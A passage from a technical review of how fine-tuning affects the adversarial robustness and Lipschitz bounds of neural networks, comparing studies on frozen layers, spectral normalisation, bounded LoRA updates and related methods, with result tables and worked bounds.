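Shafahi and colleagues also moved networks to new tasks by replacing the final layer and training only the new one on unaltered images, with all the other layers frozen. The table gives the results in per cent. The attack limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR source models and 5/255 for the ImageNet ones.

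| Source and target task | Training of source model | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 83.05 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 49.66 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 41.59 | 11.63 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 88.33 | 22.66 |
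| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.88 | 15.21 |

Target models with an adversarially trained source inherited some robustness, though less than the source model had on its own task. Part of the loss comes from the change of classes. In another experiment, Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a source model on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then froze the earlier layers and trained a new final layer. Accuracy under attack was 25.16% when the new layer was for the same classes and 15.86% when it was for the other half.

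When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the target task, it did not always keep its robustness. They describe this as forgetting, and they prevented it with techniques from lifelong learning, which tries to preserve a network's old skills while it learns new ones. They raised the accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100 model by roughly 2% and preserved its robustness, without retraining on adversarial examples. Training on unaltered images therefore does not have to destroy robustness, even when every weight can change.

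### The decline during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tracked robustness throughout fine-tuning. They started from ViT-Base, a vision transformer with no Lipschitz constraint, pre-trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,843 classes). They produced 231 fine-tuned models using seven methods and six datasets. On five of the datasets, they ran a 15-step projected gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 1/255, every 50 training steps up to step 700 and less often after that.

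On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, the models trained with BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning all reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images within 1,000 steps. Their accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell steadily to about 10%.

The early rise is unsurprising because the new final layer starts with random weights, so at first the model gets almost every image wrong, with or without an attack. The later fall is more informative because the models were by then good at the task and still lost more than half of their peak accuracy under attack. This loss is relative to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, because the source model had no Caltech-256 classes and so had no robustness on this task to compare with.

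The size of the decline depended on the target task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable while ordinary accuracy gained its last 2 percentage points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), accuracy under attack fell sharply as ordinary accuracy gained its last 10 points. Li and colleagues suggest that harder tasks force a model to rely on finer and more fragile details.

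To compare methods, they plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack at each stage of training. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and calculated the area under the curve through them. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Method | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compacter | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
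| BitFit | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| (IA)³ | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Linear probing | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LoRA | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Adapters | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

BitFit, which trains only the biases, did best on the two CIFAR datasets, and Compacter did best on the other three. Based on the areas in the paper's table, Compacter's lead over the average method was 24% on Caltech-256 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, but the paper's text swaps these two figures. It also swaps BitFit's leads on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

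Li and colleagues conclude that methods which update the attention layers tend to balance accuracy and robustness better, but the evidence is mixed. On Caltech-256, LoRA and adapters lost robustness slightly more slowly than full fine-tuning, yet they had the two smallest areas. The area also includes results from early in training, so a method can score well even if its final model is fragile. In additional runs with different LoRA ranks and adapter sizes, all the final models had low accuracy under attack, with no consistent relation to the number of trained parameters. The choice of method may therefore matter less than the table suggests for a developer who trains to convergence.

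Li and colleagues found no comparable decline in robustness to ordinary changes in image style. They fine-tuned models on one type of image, such as clip art or sketches, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar types rose and then levelled off, declining only slightly after convergence. Full fine-tuning did best, peaking at 73%, and linear probing did worst, at 61%.

### The explanation from weakly predictive features

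Li and colleagues argue that a model first uses robust features from pre-training and later learns features of the new data that are predictive but easy to disturb. They illustrate this with a simplified model adapted from work by Tsipras and colleagues.

In this model, the correct label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strongly predictive feature and d weak ones. Each weak feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small positive number. For d = 100 and η = 0.233, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 59% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 100 matches it 99% of the time. An attacker can reduce that 99% to 1% by shifting every weak feature against the label by 0.466, which is less than half the noise's standard deviation. A classifier that combines many weak features can therefore be very accurate but easily fooled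 by small changes to its input.

To represent fine-tuning, Li and colleagues start from a classifier that gives each weak feature a weight of 1/d, and add another 1/d to k of these weights. They calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k).

Under full fine-tuning, k equals d and the requirement falls to 2.33/√(2d). The paper infers that full fine-tuning lets the classifier succeed with even weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

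This calculation contains an error. It treats the k additions as if they brought in new features with independent noise, when they only increase the weight of features that the classifier already uses. A feature with weight 2/d contributes 4/d² to the variance of the score, and one with weight 1/d contributes 1/d². The total variance is therefore (d + 3k)/d² instead of (d + k)/d², and the correct requirement is

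η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k).

For d = 100, this gives 0.233 without fine-tuning, a maximum of about 0.247 when a third of the weights change, and 0.233 again under full fine-tuning. The value returns to 0.233 because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, so the score and the Lipschitz constant both double and no prediction changes, with or without an attack.

The model also gives the strongly predictive feature zero weight before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot represent a shift from strong features to weak ones. The explanation could still be correct, and the rise and fall on Caltech-256 is consistent with it. But the algebra does not support it, and the experiments measured accuracy without identifying the features the networks used.

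### Fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty

The fine-tuning objective can also affect robustness. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied penalties that make a network easier to compress by concentrating its weights in a few rows of each matrix. A developer can then remove the other rows with little loss of accuracy.

One of their experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions and can therefore classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with penalties of different strengths and tested it on ImageNet. Stronger penalties made it more vulnerable to attack.

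They also fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both transformers had been pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an attack limit of 2/255.

| Penalty strength | ViT, unaltered | ViT, under attack | Swin, unaltered | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
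| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The strongest penalty lowered the Swin Transformer's accuracy by 30.1 percentage points under attack but by only 1.4 on unaltered images. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed almost all of the damage. All three source models had ordinary pre-training and no Lipschitz constraint. The experiment compared fine-tuning with and without the penalty, so it does not show how robustness changed from the source model to the target model.

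The proposed mechanism is that concentrating the same total weight, measured as the sum of squared entries, in fewer directions makes a layer stretch those directions more, and an attacker can perturb the input along them. For example, the squared entries of the 4 × 4 identity matrix and of diag(2, 0, 0, 0) both add up to 4, but the identity has a spectral norm of 1 and the other matrix has a spectral norm of 2. In general, if only k singular values are nonzero, the spectral norm is at least the square root of the sum of squared entries, divided by √k.

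To isolate this effect, Barsbey and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on handwritten digits and held the sum of squared weights in its hidden layer constant. Accuracy under attack still fell sharply as they concentrated the singular values, and the attacks aligned more closely with the directions the layer stretched most.

Spectral normalisation would stop the largest singular value from growing, but it would not necessarily preserve robustness. Concentration could instead shrink the singular values in other directions, reducing the margins of predictions that depend on those directions.

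Freezing the earlier layers preserves this weakness, just as it preserved robustness in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments. Barsbey and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with the penalty, froze it and fitted a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The stronger the penalty during training on CIFAR-100, the less robust the CIFAR-10 model was.

Barsbey and colleagues also removed parts of an adversarially trained network and then fine-tuned the rest. As they removed more of the network, accuracy under attack after fine-tuning fell much faster than ordinary accuracy. The same happened when they included adversarial examples in the fine-tuning. They see this as a separate harm from fine-tuning, but the experiment covers only networks that have already had parts removed.

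### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that fine-tuned networks were more robust than networks of the same architecture trained only on the target data. Their source models were convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way, without a Lipschitz constraint. Four of the five transfers were between sets of digit images, and the fifth was between two sets of small photographs.

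The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. It was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights. The largest reported gain came from a network trained on house numbers and fine-tuned on 600 handwritten digits. With changes limited to one sixteenth of the brightness range, its accuracy under attack was 84.96%, compared with 50.86% for the network trained from scratch. Fine-tuned networks were more robust in all five transfers.

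The benefit was especially clear when target data were scarce. With 50 labelled digits, the network trained from scratch was 71.45% accurate under a weaker attack, and the fine-tuned one was 14.04 percentage points more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness improves because the fine-tuned network has learned from more data in total.

They also suggest that fine-tuning makes the loss less sensitive to the input. At the test images, the gradient of the loss was usually smaller in the fine-tuned network, but this does not show that the network had a lower Lipschitz constant. The usual classification loss becomes almost flat when a network is confident in the right answer, so its gradient can be small even where the class scores change steeply. Gradients at test images also provide little evidence about the steepest slope elsewhere.

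Fine-tuned networks did much worse against a second attack, in which Zhang and colleagues created adversarial examples using only the source model and tried them on the target model. An attacker can do this without access to the target model, and many source models are public. In the transfer from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 17.53% at the largest perturbation limit. A network trained from scratch on USPS stayed above 80% on the same adversarial examples.

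The examples from the source model fooled that fine-tuned network more often than the white-box attack did. An attacker who knows the network's weights could use the same examples, so the network's true robust accuracy at this limit is at most 17.53%, and the white-box result overstated it. The single-step attack may also have overstated robustness in the other transfers, by an unknown amount. The gains from fine-tuning are therefore evidence of resistance to one weak attack, and it is unclear how much of them would remain under a stronger one.

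### How the baseline changes the answer

The results differ partly because each study compared fine-tuned models with something else.

| Study | Source model | Lipschitz constraint on source | Baseline | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Adversarially trained residual networks | None | The source model | Kept when only the final layers changed, lost when many blocks did |
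| Li and colleagues | Ordinarily trained vision transformer | None | The best stage of fine-tuning | About 25% down to about 10% on Caltech-256 |
| Barsbey and colleagues | Ordinarily trained transformers | None | Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38.4% down to 8.3% for Swin |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinarily trained convolutional networks | None | Training from scratch | 50.86% up to 84.96% in one transfer |

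How much robustness a fine-tuned model appears to have lost depends on the baseline. Shafahi and colleagues gave an adversarially trained ImageNet network a new final layer for CIFAR-10, and the resulting model had 22.66% accuracy under attack. The source model had about 27% on ImageNet, so by that comparison most of the robustness was kept. The same architecture with an ordinarily trained source had only 0.01%, so almost all of the new model's robustness came from the adversarially trained source. But 22.66% is less than half of the 53.11% they reached by training the architecture adversarially on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

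The findings of Li and Zhang can therefore both be true. Robustness could peak early in fine-tuning, decline, and still end up higher than in a network trained from scratch. Neither group tested this. Li and colleagues did not compare their models with networks trained from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how robustness changed during fine-tuning.

The difference in attacks is harder to reconcile. Ordinarily trained networks have so little robustness that a moderately stronger attack removes it. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiment, an ordinarily trained vision transformer had 11.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack limit of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. When Shafahi and colleagues transferred from ordinarily trained CIFAR networks, accuracy under attack also ended at 0.00%. When such a network is the source model, fine-tuning can only increase or reduce a small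 amount of incidental resistance.

Li and colleagues tested many more models, but the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues are more relevant to the loss of a defence because the source models in those experiments started with substantial robustness and some lost it. However, adversarial training and Lipschitz constraints protect a network in different ways, so even this evidence applies only indirectly to constrained networks.

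### The missing direct test

A direct test would be to fine-tune a spectrally normalised or 1-Lipschitz network without its constraint, and measure the layerwise bound, certified robust accuracy and accuracy under attack before and after. Fine-tuning a second copy with the constraint in place would show how much of any loss came from removing it. The constraint could easily be lost in practice, because standard software doesn't enforce it when someone fine-tunes the stored weight matrices of a 1-Lipschitz network.

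None of the studies discussed here is such a test. They make a loss of robustness plausible, but they cannot show whether it would come from a higher Lipschitz bound, smaller margins or both. To separate these causes, researchers could first fine-tune on new images of the same classes, so that certified robust accuracy is measured on the same task before and after. They could then repeat this with new classes, where the source model's margins no longer apply.

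## The case for keeping the constraint during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning does not limit how much the changed layers can amplify a perturbation. If this is why robustness declines, a developer could preserve robustness by imposing a Lipschitz constraint during fine-tuning. The most direct evidence for this view comes from *CARTL*, in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned robust networks on new tasks with and without spectral normalisation.

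### Retraining more of a robust network

Chen and colleagues adversarially trained wide residual networks without a Lipschitz constraint, then transferred one from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In both cases, they froze the early blocks and trained the last k blocks on unaltered images from the new task.

The retrained blocks started from the source model's weights and learned a new task, unlike those in the block experiment by Shafahi and colleagues. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255.

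When only the final layer was retrained, the target models were not very accurate on unaltered images, which also limited their accuracy under attack. Retraining a few more blocks improved both. As more blocks were retrained, accuracy on unaltered images kept rising, but accuracy under attack fell quickly and ended close to zero. In the transfer to CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 25.23% with four retrained blocks, 25.38% with six and 18.54% with eight.

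Chen and colleagues attribute the early rise to better accuracy in general, and the fall to changes in the earlier layers, which had computed features that an attacker could not easily disturb.

### Normalising the retrained layers

Their remedy has two parts, the first of which applies to the source model. During adversarial training, they penalise the distance between the features of an image and those of its adversarial version, measured at the last layer that will later be frozen. The developer therefore has to choose k before training the source model, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

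The second part, non-expansive fine-tuning, constrains the retrained layers. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm σ(W) and multiplies it by a chosen factor β between 0 and 1:

W* = β · W / σ(W).

An adversarial change to the image alters the frozen layers' features. The retrained layers can amplify this change in the features by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants, so it cannot grow if the product is at most 1. Chen and colleagues also average the two branches of each residual block instead of adding them, so that combining them does not raise the bound. Fine-tuning needs no adversarial examples, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training.

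They tested the parts separately in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack.

| Source training | Fine-tuning | 4 blocks | 6 blocks | 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 83.22 / 25.23 | 86.92 / 25.38 | 90.82 / 18.54 |
| Adversarial | Non-expansive | 83.72 / 26.29 | 86.87 / 27.95 | 90.92 / 29.97 |
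| Adversarial with feature penalty | Non-expansive | 85.51 / 28.47 | 87.79 / 30.94 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

Non-expansive fine-tuning of eight blocks raised accuracy under attack by 11.43 percentage points and barely changed ordinary accuracy. With four blocks, it raised accuracy under attack by only 1.06 points. This fits the argument, since a longer chain of unconstrained layers can amplify a difference more. The feature penalty added 2 to 3 points with four or six blocks but made the result slightly worse with eight.

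The choice of β made a large difference. These results are for source models with the feature penalty, at the weaker of the two strengths tested.

| Retrained blocks | β = 1 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.41 / 25.75 | 85.47 / 27.14 | 85.51 / 28.47 |
| 6 | 87.66 / 25.97 | 88.07 / 27.64 | 87.79 / 30.94 |
| 8 | 91.71 / 17.62 | 91.10 / 21.60 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

With eight blocks and β = 1, accuracy under attack was 17.62%, or 16.36% with the stronger feature penalty. Both are below the 18.54% from ordinary fine-tuning, although that baseline started from a source model trained without the penalty. Spectral normalisation alone therefore did not produce the gain, which appeared only when Chen and colleagues shrank the layers well below a norm of 1. This complicates the claim that fine-tuning loses robustness because it drops a constraint.

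A smaller β cannot help just by shrinking all the class scores, because that changes no prediction. It may instead help the retrained blocks pass on the frozen layers' robust features with less alteration. In a wide residual block, batch normalisation follows the first convolution and largely cancels the factor β there. The second convolution's output is averaged directly with the block's input, so a small β gives more weight to the input. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

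*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) avoids the cancellation by comparing 18-layer residual networks without batch normalisation, trained with different limits on their layers' spectral norms. Individual networks became more robust as the limit fell, although adversarial examples also transferred more often between networks. This supports tighter limits during training, but the experiment did not test fine-tuning.

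### Freezing batch normalisation

Chen and colleagues also found that batch normalisation affects how much robustness carries over. They compared two ways of keeping the source model's batch-normalisation values, this time without non-expansive fine-tuning. One freezes the learned factors and offsets in the retrained layers, and the other freezes the running means and variances in the layers whose weights are already frozen.

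| Transfer | Neither | Learned factors and offsets | Running estimates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 8 blocks | 91.17 / 14.36 | 90.70 / 17.41 | 90.86 / 14.89 | 90.84 / 18.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, 6 blocks | 93.02 / 30.22 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 88.94 / 34.53 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 6 blocks | 95.29 / 3.88 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 94.86 / 11.52 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 5 blocks | 93.47 / 4.71 | 93.41 / 5.64 | 92.92 / 12.45 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

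Freezing both the weights and the running estimates of the early layers gave the highest accuracy under attack in every transfer. For SVHN with five retrained blocks, freezing the running estimates as well as the weights raised this accuracy from 4.71% to 12.45%. The weights of the early layers were the same in both cases, so the new data had made those layers less robust only by changing their running estimates. Freezing the estimates lowered ordinary accuracy most for GTSRB, by almost 4 points.

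Chen and colleagues could not freeze every running mean and variance, because the network had difficulty learning the new task when they also froze those in the retrained layers.

### How far the CARTL results reach

The full method also beat ordinary fine-tuning in four other transfers. The largest gain was from CIFAR-100 to GTSRB, where accuracy under attack rose from 30.25% to 47.34% and ordinary accuracy from 80.40% to 83.07%. In the other three, all to SVHN, the gains under attack ranged from about 4.6 to 10.1 percentage points. These comparisons include the feature penalty, so they do not isolate the effect of the constraint.

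Chen and colleagues also compared their method with the lifelong-learning technique that Shafahi and colleagues had used, which penalises changes in the features just before the final layer. When transferring to CIFAR-10, the lifelong-learning technique reached 74.87% ordinary accuracy and 17.59% accuracy under attack with the strongest penalty, and 89.87% and 0.22% with the weakest. The constrained model scored higher than both on each measure, with 91.30% and 29.34%.

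The evidence is still narrow. All the accuracy under attack was measured on small images, using projected gradient descent with one perturbation limit. Chen and colleagues did not certify any predictions.

Non-expansive fine-tuning would not have provided a certificate in any case. It calculates a convolution's norm from the reshaped kernel, which can understate the true norm, and it leaves the multipliers of batch normalisation out of the bound. The resulting layers can therefore still expand distances.

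The source models also had no Lipschitz constraint to keep, so the experiment shows only that adding one can preserve some of the robustness from adversarial training. Testing whether an existing constraint continues to protect a model would require a source model that already has one, such as LipNeXt. Hu and colleagues could fine-tune it with the same optimiser to keep its weight matrices orthogonal.

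### Limiting the change instead of the weights

A developer can also limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its source. In *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023) take an ordinary training step, then compare each row of a weight matrix with the same row in the source model. If the absolute differences in a row add up to more than a limit γ, they scale the differences down until the total is γ. They repeat this after every step.

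Suppose a row of the source matrix is (1, 0) and a training step has moved it to (1.3, −0.1). The absolute differences add up to 0.4. With γ = 0.2, the method halves both differences, and the row becomes (1.15, −0.05).

Fast Trainable Projection learns a separate limit, γ, on how far each layer can depart from the source model during training. Each γ starts close to zero. It rises if the next batch of data indicates that a larger departure would reduce the loss, and otherwise it falls. An earlier method learned these limits on separate validation data. Fast Trainable Projection is about 35% faster than that method because it reuses gradients that training has already computed.

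The argument that this protects robustness rests on a short lemma. Let h₀ be the source model, h the target model and Δ = h − h₀ the change in the function. Suppose h₀ has Lipschitz constant L₀ and Δ has Lipschitz constant L_d. For any two inputs x and x′,

h(x) − h(x′) = [h₀(x) − h₀(x′)] + [Δ(x) − Δ(x′)].

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L_d) · ‖x − x′‖.

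The target model's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most L₀ + L_d. If a 1-Lipschitz network changes by a function with constant 0.1, the new constant is at most 1.1. A prediction with a margin of 0.7 then has a certified radius of at least 0.45, down from 0.495, if fine-tuning has not reduced the margin. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) applies the same inequality to fully fine-tuned language models and assumes that their inputs stay within a bounded region.

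Limiting L_d is useful for certification only if the source model's Lipschitz constant, L₀, was already small. Exchanging the roles of the two models in the lemma shows that the target's constant is at least L₀ − L_d, so an ordinary pre-trained network with a very large Lipschitz constant will still have a very large one after a small change.

A second lemma connects L_d to the row limits. For a single linear layer, the change in output i differs between x and x′ by the difference between the old and new row i, multiplied by x − x′. In absolute value, this product is at most γ times the largest absolute coordinate of x − x′. The change in the layer is therefore γ-Lipschitz when distance is the largest absolute coordinate difference.

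The limit is weaker for Euclidean distance. If every row changes by γ in the same position, a layer with n outputs can stretch the corresponding input direction by an additional γ√n, or about 28γ when n is 768. The lemma also covers only one layer, and later layers can amplify a change made in an earlier one.

In their main experiments, Tian and colleagues tested how well models perform on unfamiliar kinds of images, not how well they resist adversarial attacks. They fine-tuned a residual network from CLIP on photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy on these four was 39.94% with their method and 34.18% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on photographs also rose, from 80.93% to 84.22%. An older method with one fixed γ for all layers did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both, so a badly chosen constraint can reduce accuracy.

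The gain was larger for labelling the regions of a photograph. On images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness changes, the average score for overlap with the correct regions rose from 44.00 to 58.45. These improvements may not carry over to adversarial attacks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack fell during fine-tuning even though accuracy on unfamiliar image styles held up.

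### Frozen features and a small final layer

The strictest way to limit the change is to freeze everything except the final layer. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how much robustness this preserves. The classifier is f(x) = Wg(x), where g computes the frozen features and W is the new final layer. W_y is the row of W for the predicted class y, and W_j is the row for any other class j.

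When an attacker adds δ to the input, the lead of y over j changes by

(W_y − W_j) · [g(x + δ) − g(x)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ in size. The prediction therefore cannot change if, for every other class j, the movement of the features is smaller than

(f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

If g has a known Lipschitz bound L_g, a perturbation δ moves the features by at most L_g · ‖δ‖, so dividing the smallest of these ratios by L_g gives a certified radius for the target model. This applies the refinement by Tsuzuku and colleagues to a new final layer. A developer who freezes a 1-Lipschitz network and fits a new final layer can thus certify the new predictions without constraining that layer, although the radii may be small if the old features separate the new classes badly.

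Nern and colleagues had no such bound on g, because their source models were adversarially trained networks. They used an attack to estimate how far the features move, which may miss the worst case. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 13.4% of the test images met their condition, and 42.2% were still classified correctly under attack. Every image that met the condition resisted the attack, but this does not prove robustness without a bound on g.

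Their other theorem concerns the loss and favours a small final layer. The usual classification loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score, and the score of class i changes by at most ‖W_i‖ times the movement of the features. On a given set of images, the average increase in loss under attack is therefore at most

2 · (length of the longest row of W) · (average largest movement of the features).

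For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the longest row had length 4.4 and the average movement was 0.98. The theorem limits the increase in loss to 8.6, and the attack achieved 0.74. With a penalty on large weights, the longest row shrank to 2.1 and the attack increased the loss by only 0.46. With the penalty, the increase was also smaller in four of the five other transfers and unchanged in the fifth.

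A smaller increase in loss does not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. Halving every entry of W halves all the leads and all the distances between rows, so the ratios in the first theorem stay the same. A weight penalty improves the ratios only if it also changes the relative sizes or directions of the rows.

Nern and colleagues compared training only a new final layer with two kinds of full fine-tuning, one that trained all the weights from the start and one that trained the final layer first. The attack limit was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 source and 1/255 for the ImageNet source. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and streets.

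| Transfer | Final layer only | All weights | Final layer, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
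| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

With the CIFAR-100 source, freezing the features preserved far more robustness but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. With the ImageNet source, the frozen features did worse on both measures. Full fine-tuning on unaltered images raised accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 0.0% to 63.5%.

The reason seems to be that the ImageNet features were robust only on images similar to those the network had trained on. The attack moved the features by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to ImageNet size, and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images.

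A Lipschitz bound would rule out this kind of failure. A change within the limit of 1/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74 at this image size, so a 1-Lipschitz network could not move the features by more than 1.74 on any dataset. The ImageNet network moved them by 53.2, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 30, even though it looked stable on its own data. This is a strong argument for constraining the source model.

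### Bounded updates for language models and LoRA

Recent methods apply similar limits to LoRA. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, bound every singular value of the update. They use a formula that turns any trainable values into two matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, and form the update as

2BᵀSA,

where S is a diagonal matrix of chosen limits.

With rank 1, A and B are single rows of lengths a and b, with a² + b² = 1. The spectral norm of BᵀA is ab, which is at most ½, so the factor of 2 makes the largest norm equal to the limit in S. The formula can produce every update within the chosen rank and limits. The norm of the fine-tuned layer is at most the norm of the original matrix plus the largest limit, so a layer with norm 1 and an update limit of 0.1 has a norm of at most 1.1 after fine-tuning.

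The main experiments tested forgetting and training stability and did not include adversarial attacks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer from ImageNet to SVHN, using either ordinary LoRA or an update with a bound on the sum of its singular values, which also bounds the largest one. With ordinary LoRA, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from around 80% to below 10%. With the bounded update, ImageNet accuracy stayed high and the model still learned SVHN.

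They also fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on mathematical problems. At the highest of three learning rates, ordinary LoRA training failed, whereas the bounded version reached 83.3% accuracy, though it took about 9% longer to train. Both experiments started from ordinary pre-trained models, so they show that a norm bound can be practical at this scale, but they do not show that it preserves a defence.

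*CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues, 2026) constrains an additional adapter instead of the LoRA update. The adapter contains a matrix with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The spectral norm of such a matrix is always exactly 1. It cannot be higher because the matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder a vector's entries, and it cannot be lower because the matrix leaves a vector of equal entries unchanged. The paper's 867 measurements of 1.0 therefore confirm that the normalisation works, but they do not measure robustness.

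The rest of the model, including its LoRA updates, is unconstrained. In a test on five successive subjects, a language model with the constrained adapter forgot almost nothing, but a model with a frozen base and a separate LoRA update for each subject also forgot almost nothing. The constrained adapter improved the loss by about 2% over that baseline. Nayudu and colleagues work for a company that withholds parts of the method, so other researchers cannot fully reproduce the results. Nayudu and colleagues do not claim to have proved a Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

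*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) gives a certificate against an attacker who tampers with some of the examples used for adaptation. One version makes the feature encoder Lipschitz by randomised smoothing and puts no spectral constraint on the weight matrices.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the main alternative to these constraints. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines it with LoRA on CLIP. In one ImageNet test, adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack from ordinary LoRA's 5.12% to 38.42%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 71.52% to 67.63%. In another setting, the most robust version lowered ordinary accuracy from 70.24% to 42.88%. CLIP had no Lipschitz constraint before fine-tuning, and the test provides no certificates. Still, a constrained method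 would have to compete with gains of this size.

A constraint on norms may also not restrict everything that fine-tuning changes. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a language model leaves the singular values of its weight matrices nearly fixed and mainly rotates the singular vectors, the directions that the matrices stretch or shrink. If the same happened in a spectrally normalised classifier, its layerwise bound would barely change even without enforcement, but its true Lipschitz constant could still rise. In the two-layer example from the beginning, W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2) give a true constant of 1. If fine-tuning turned W₂ into diag(2, 0.5), the layerwise bound would stay at 4 because the singular values would be the same, but the true constant would rise to 4.

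## Whether the bound survives a change of weights

Fine-tuning can leave a layerwise bound unchanged or raise it without limit, depending on where the normalisation happens. Suppose a layer recomputes W / σ(W) on every forward pass, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W. The matrix that multiplies the input then has a spectral norm of 1 however fine-tuning changes W. The same is true of 1-Lipschitz layers that compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters.

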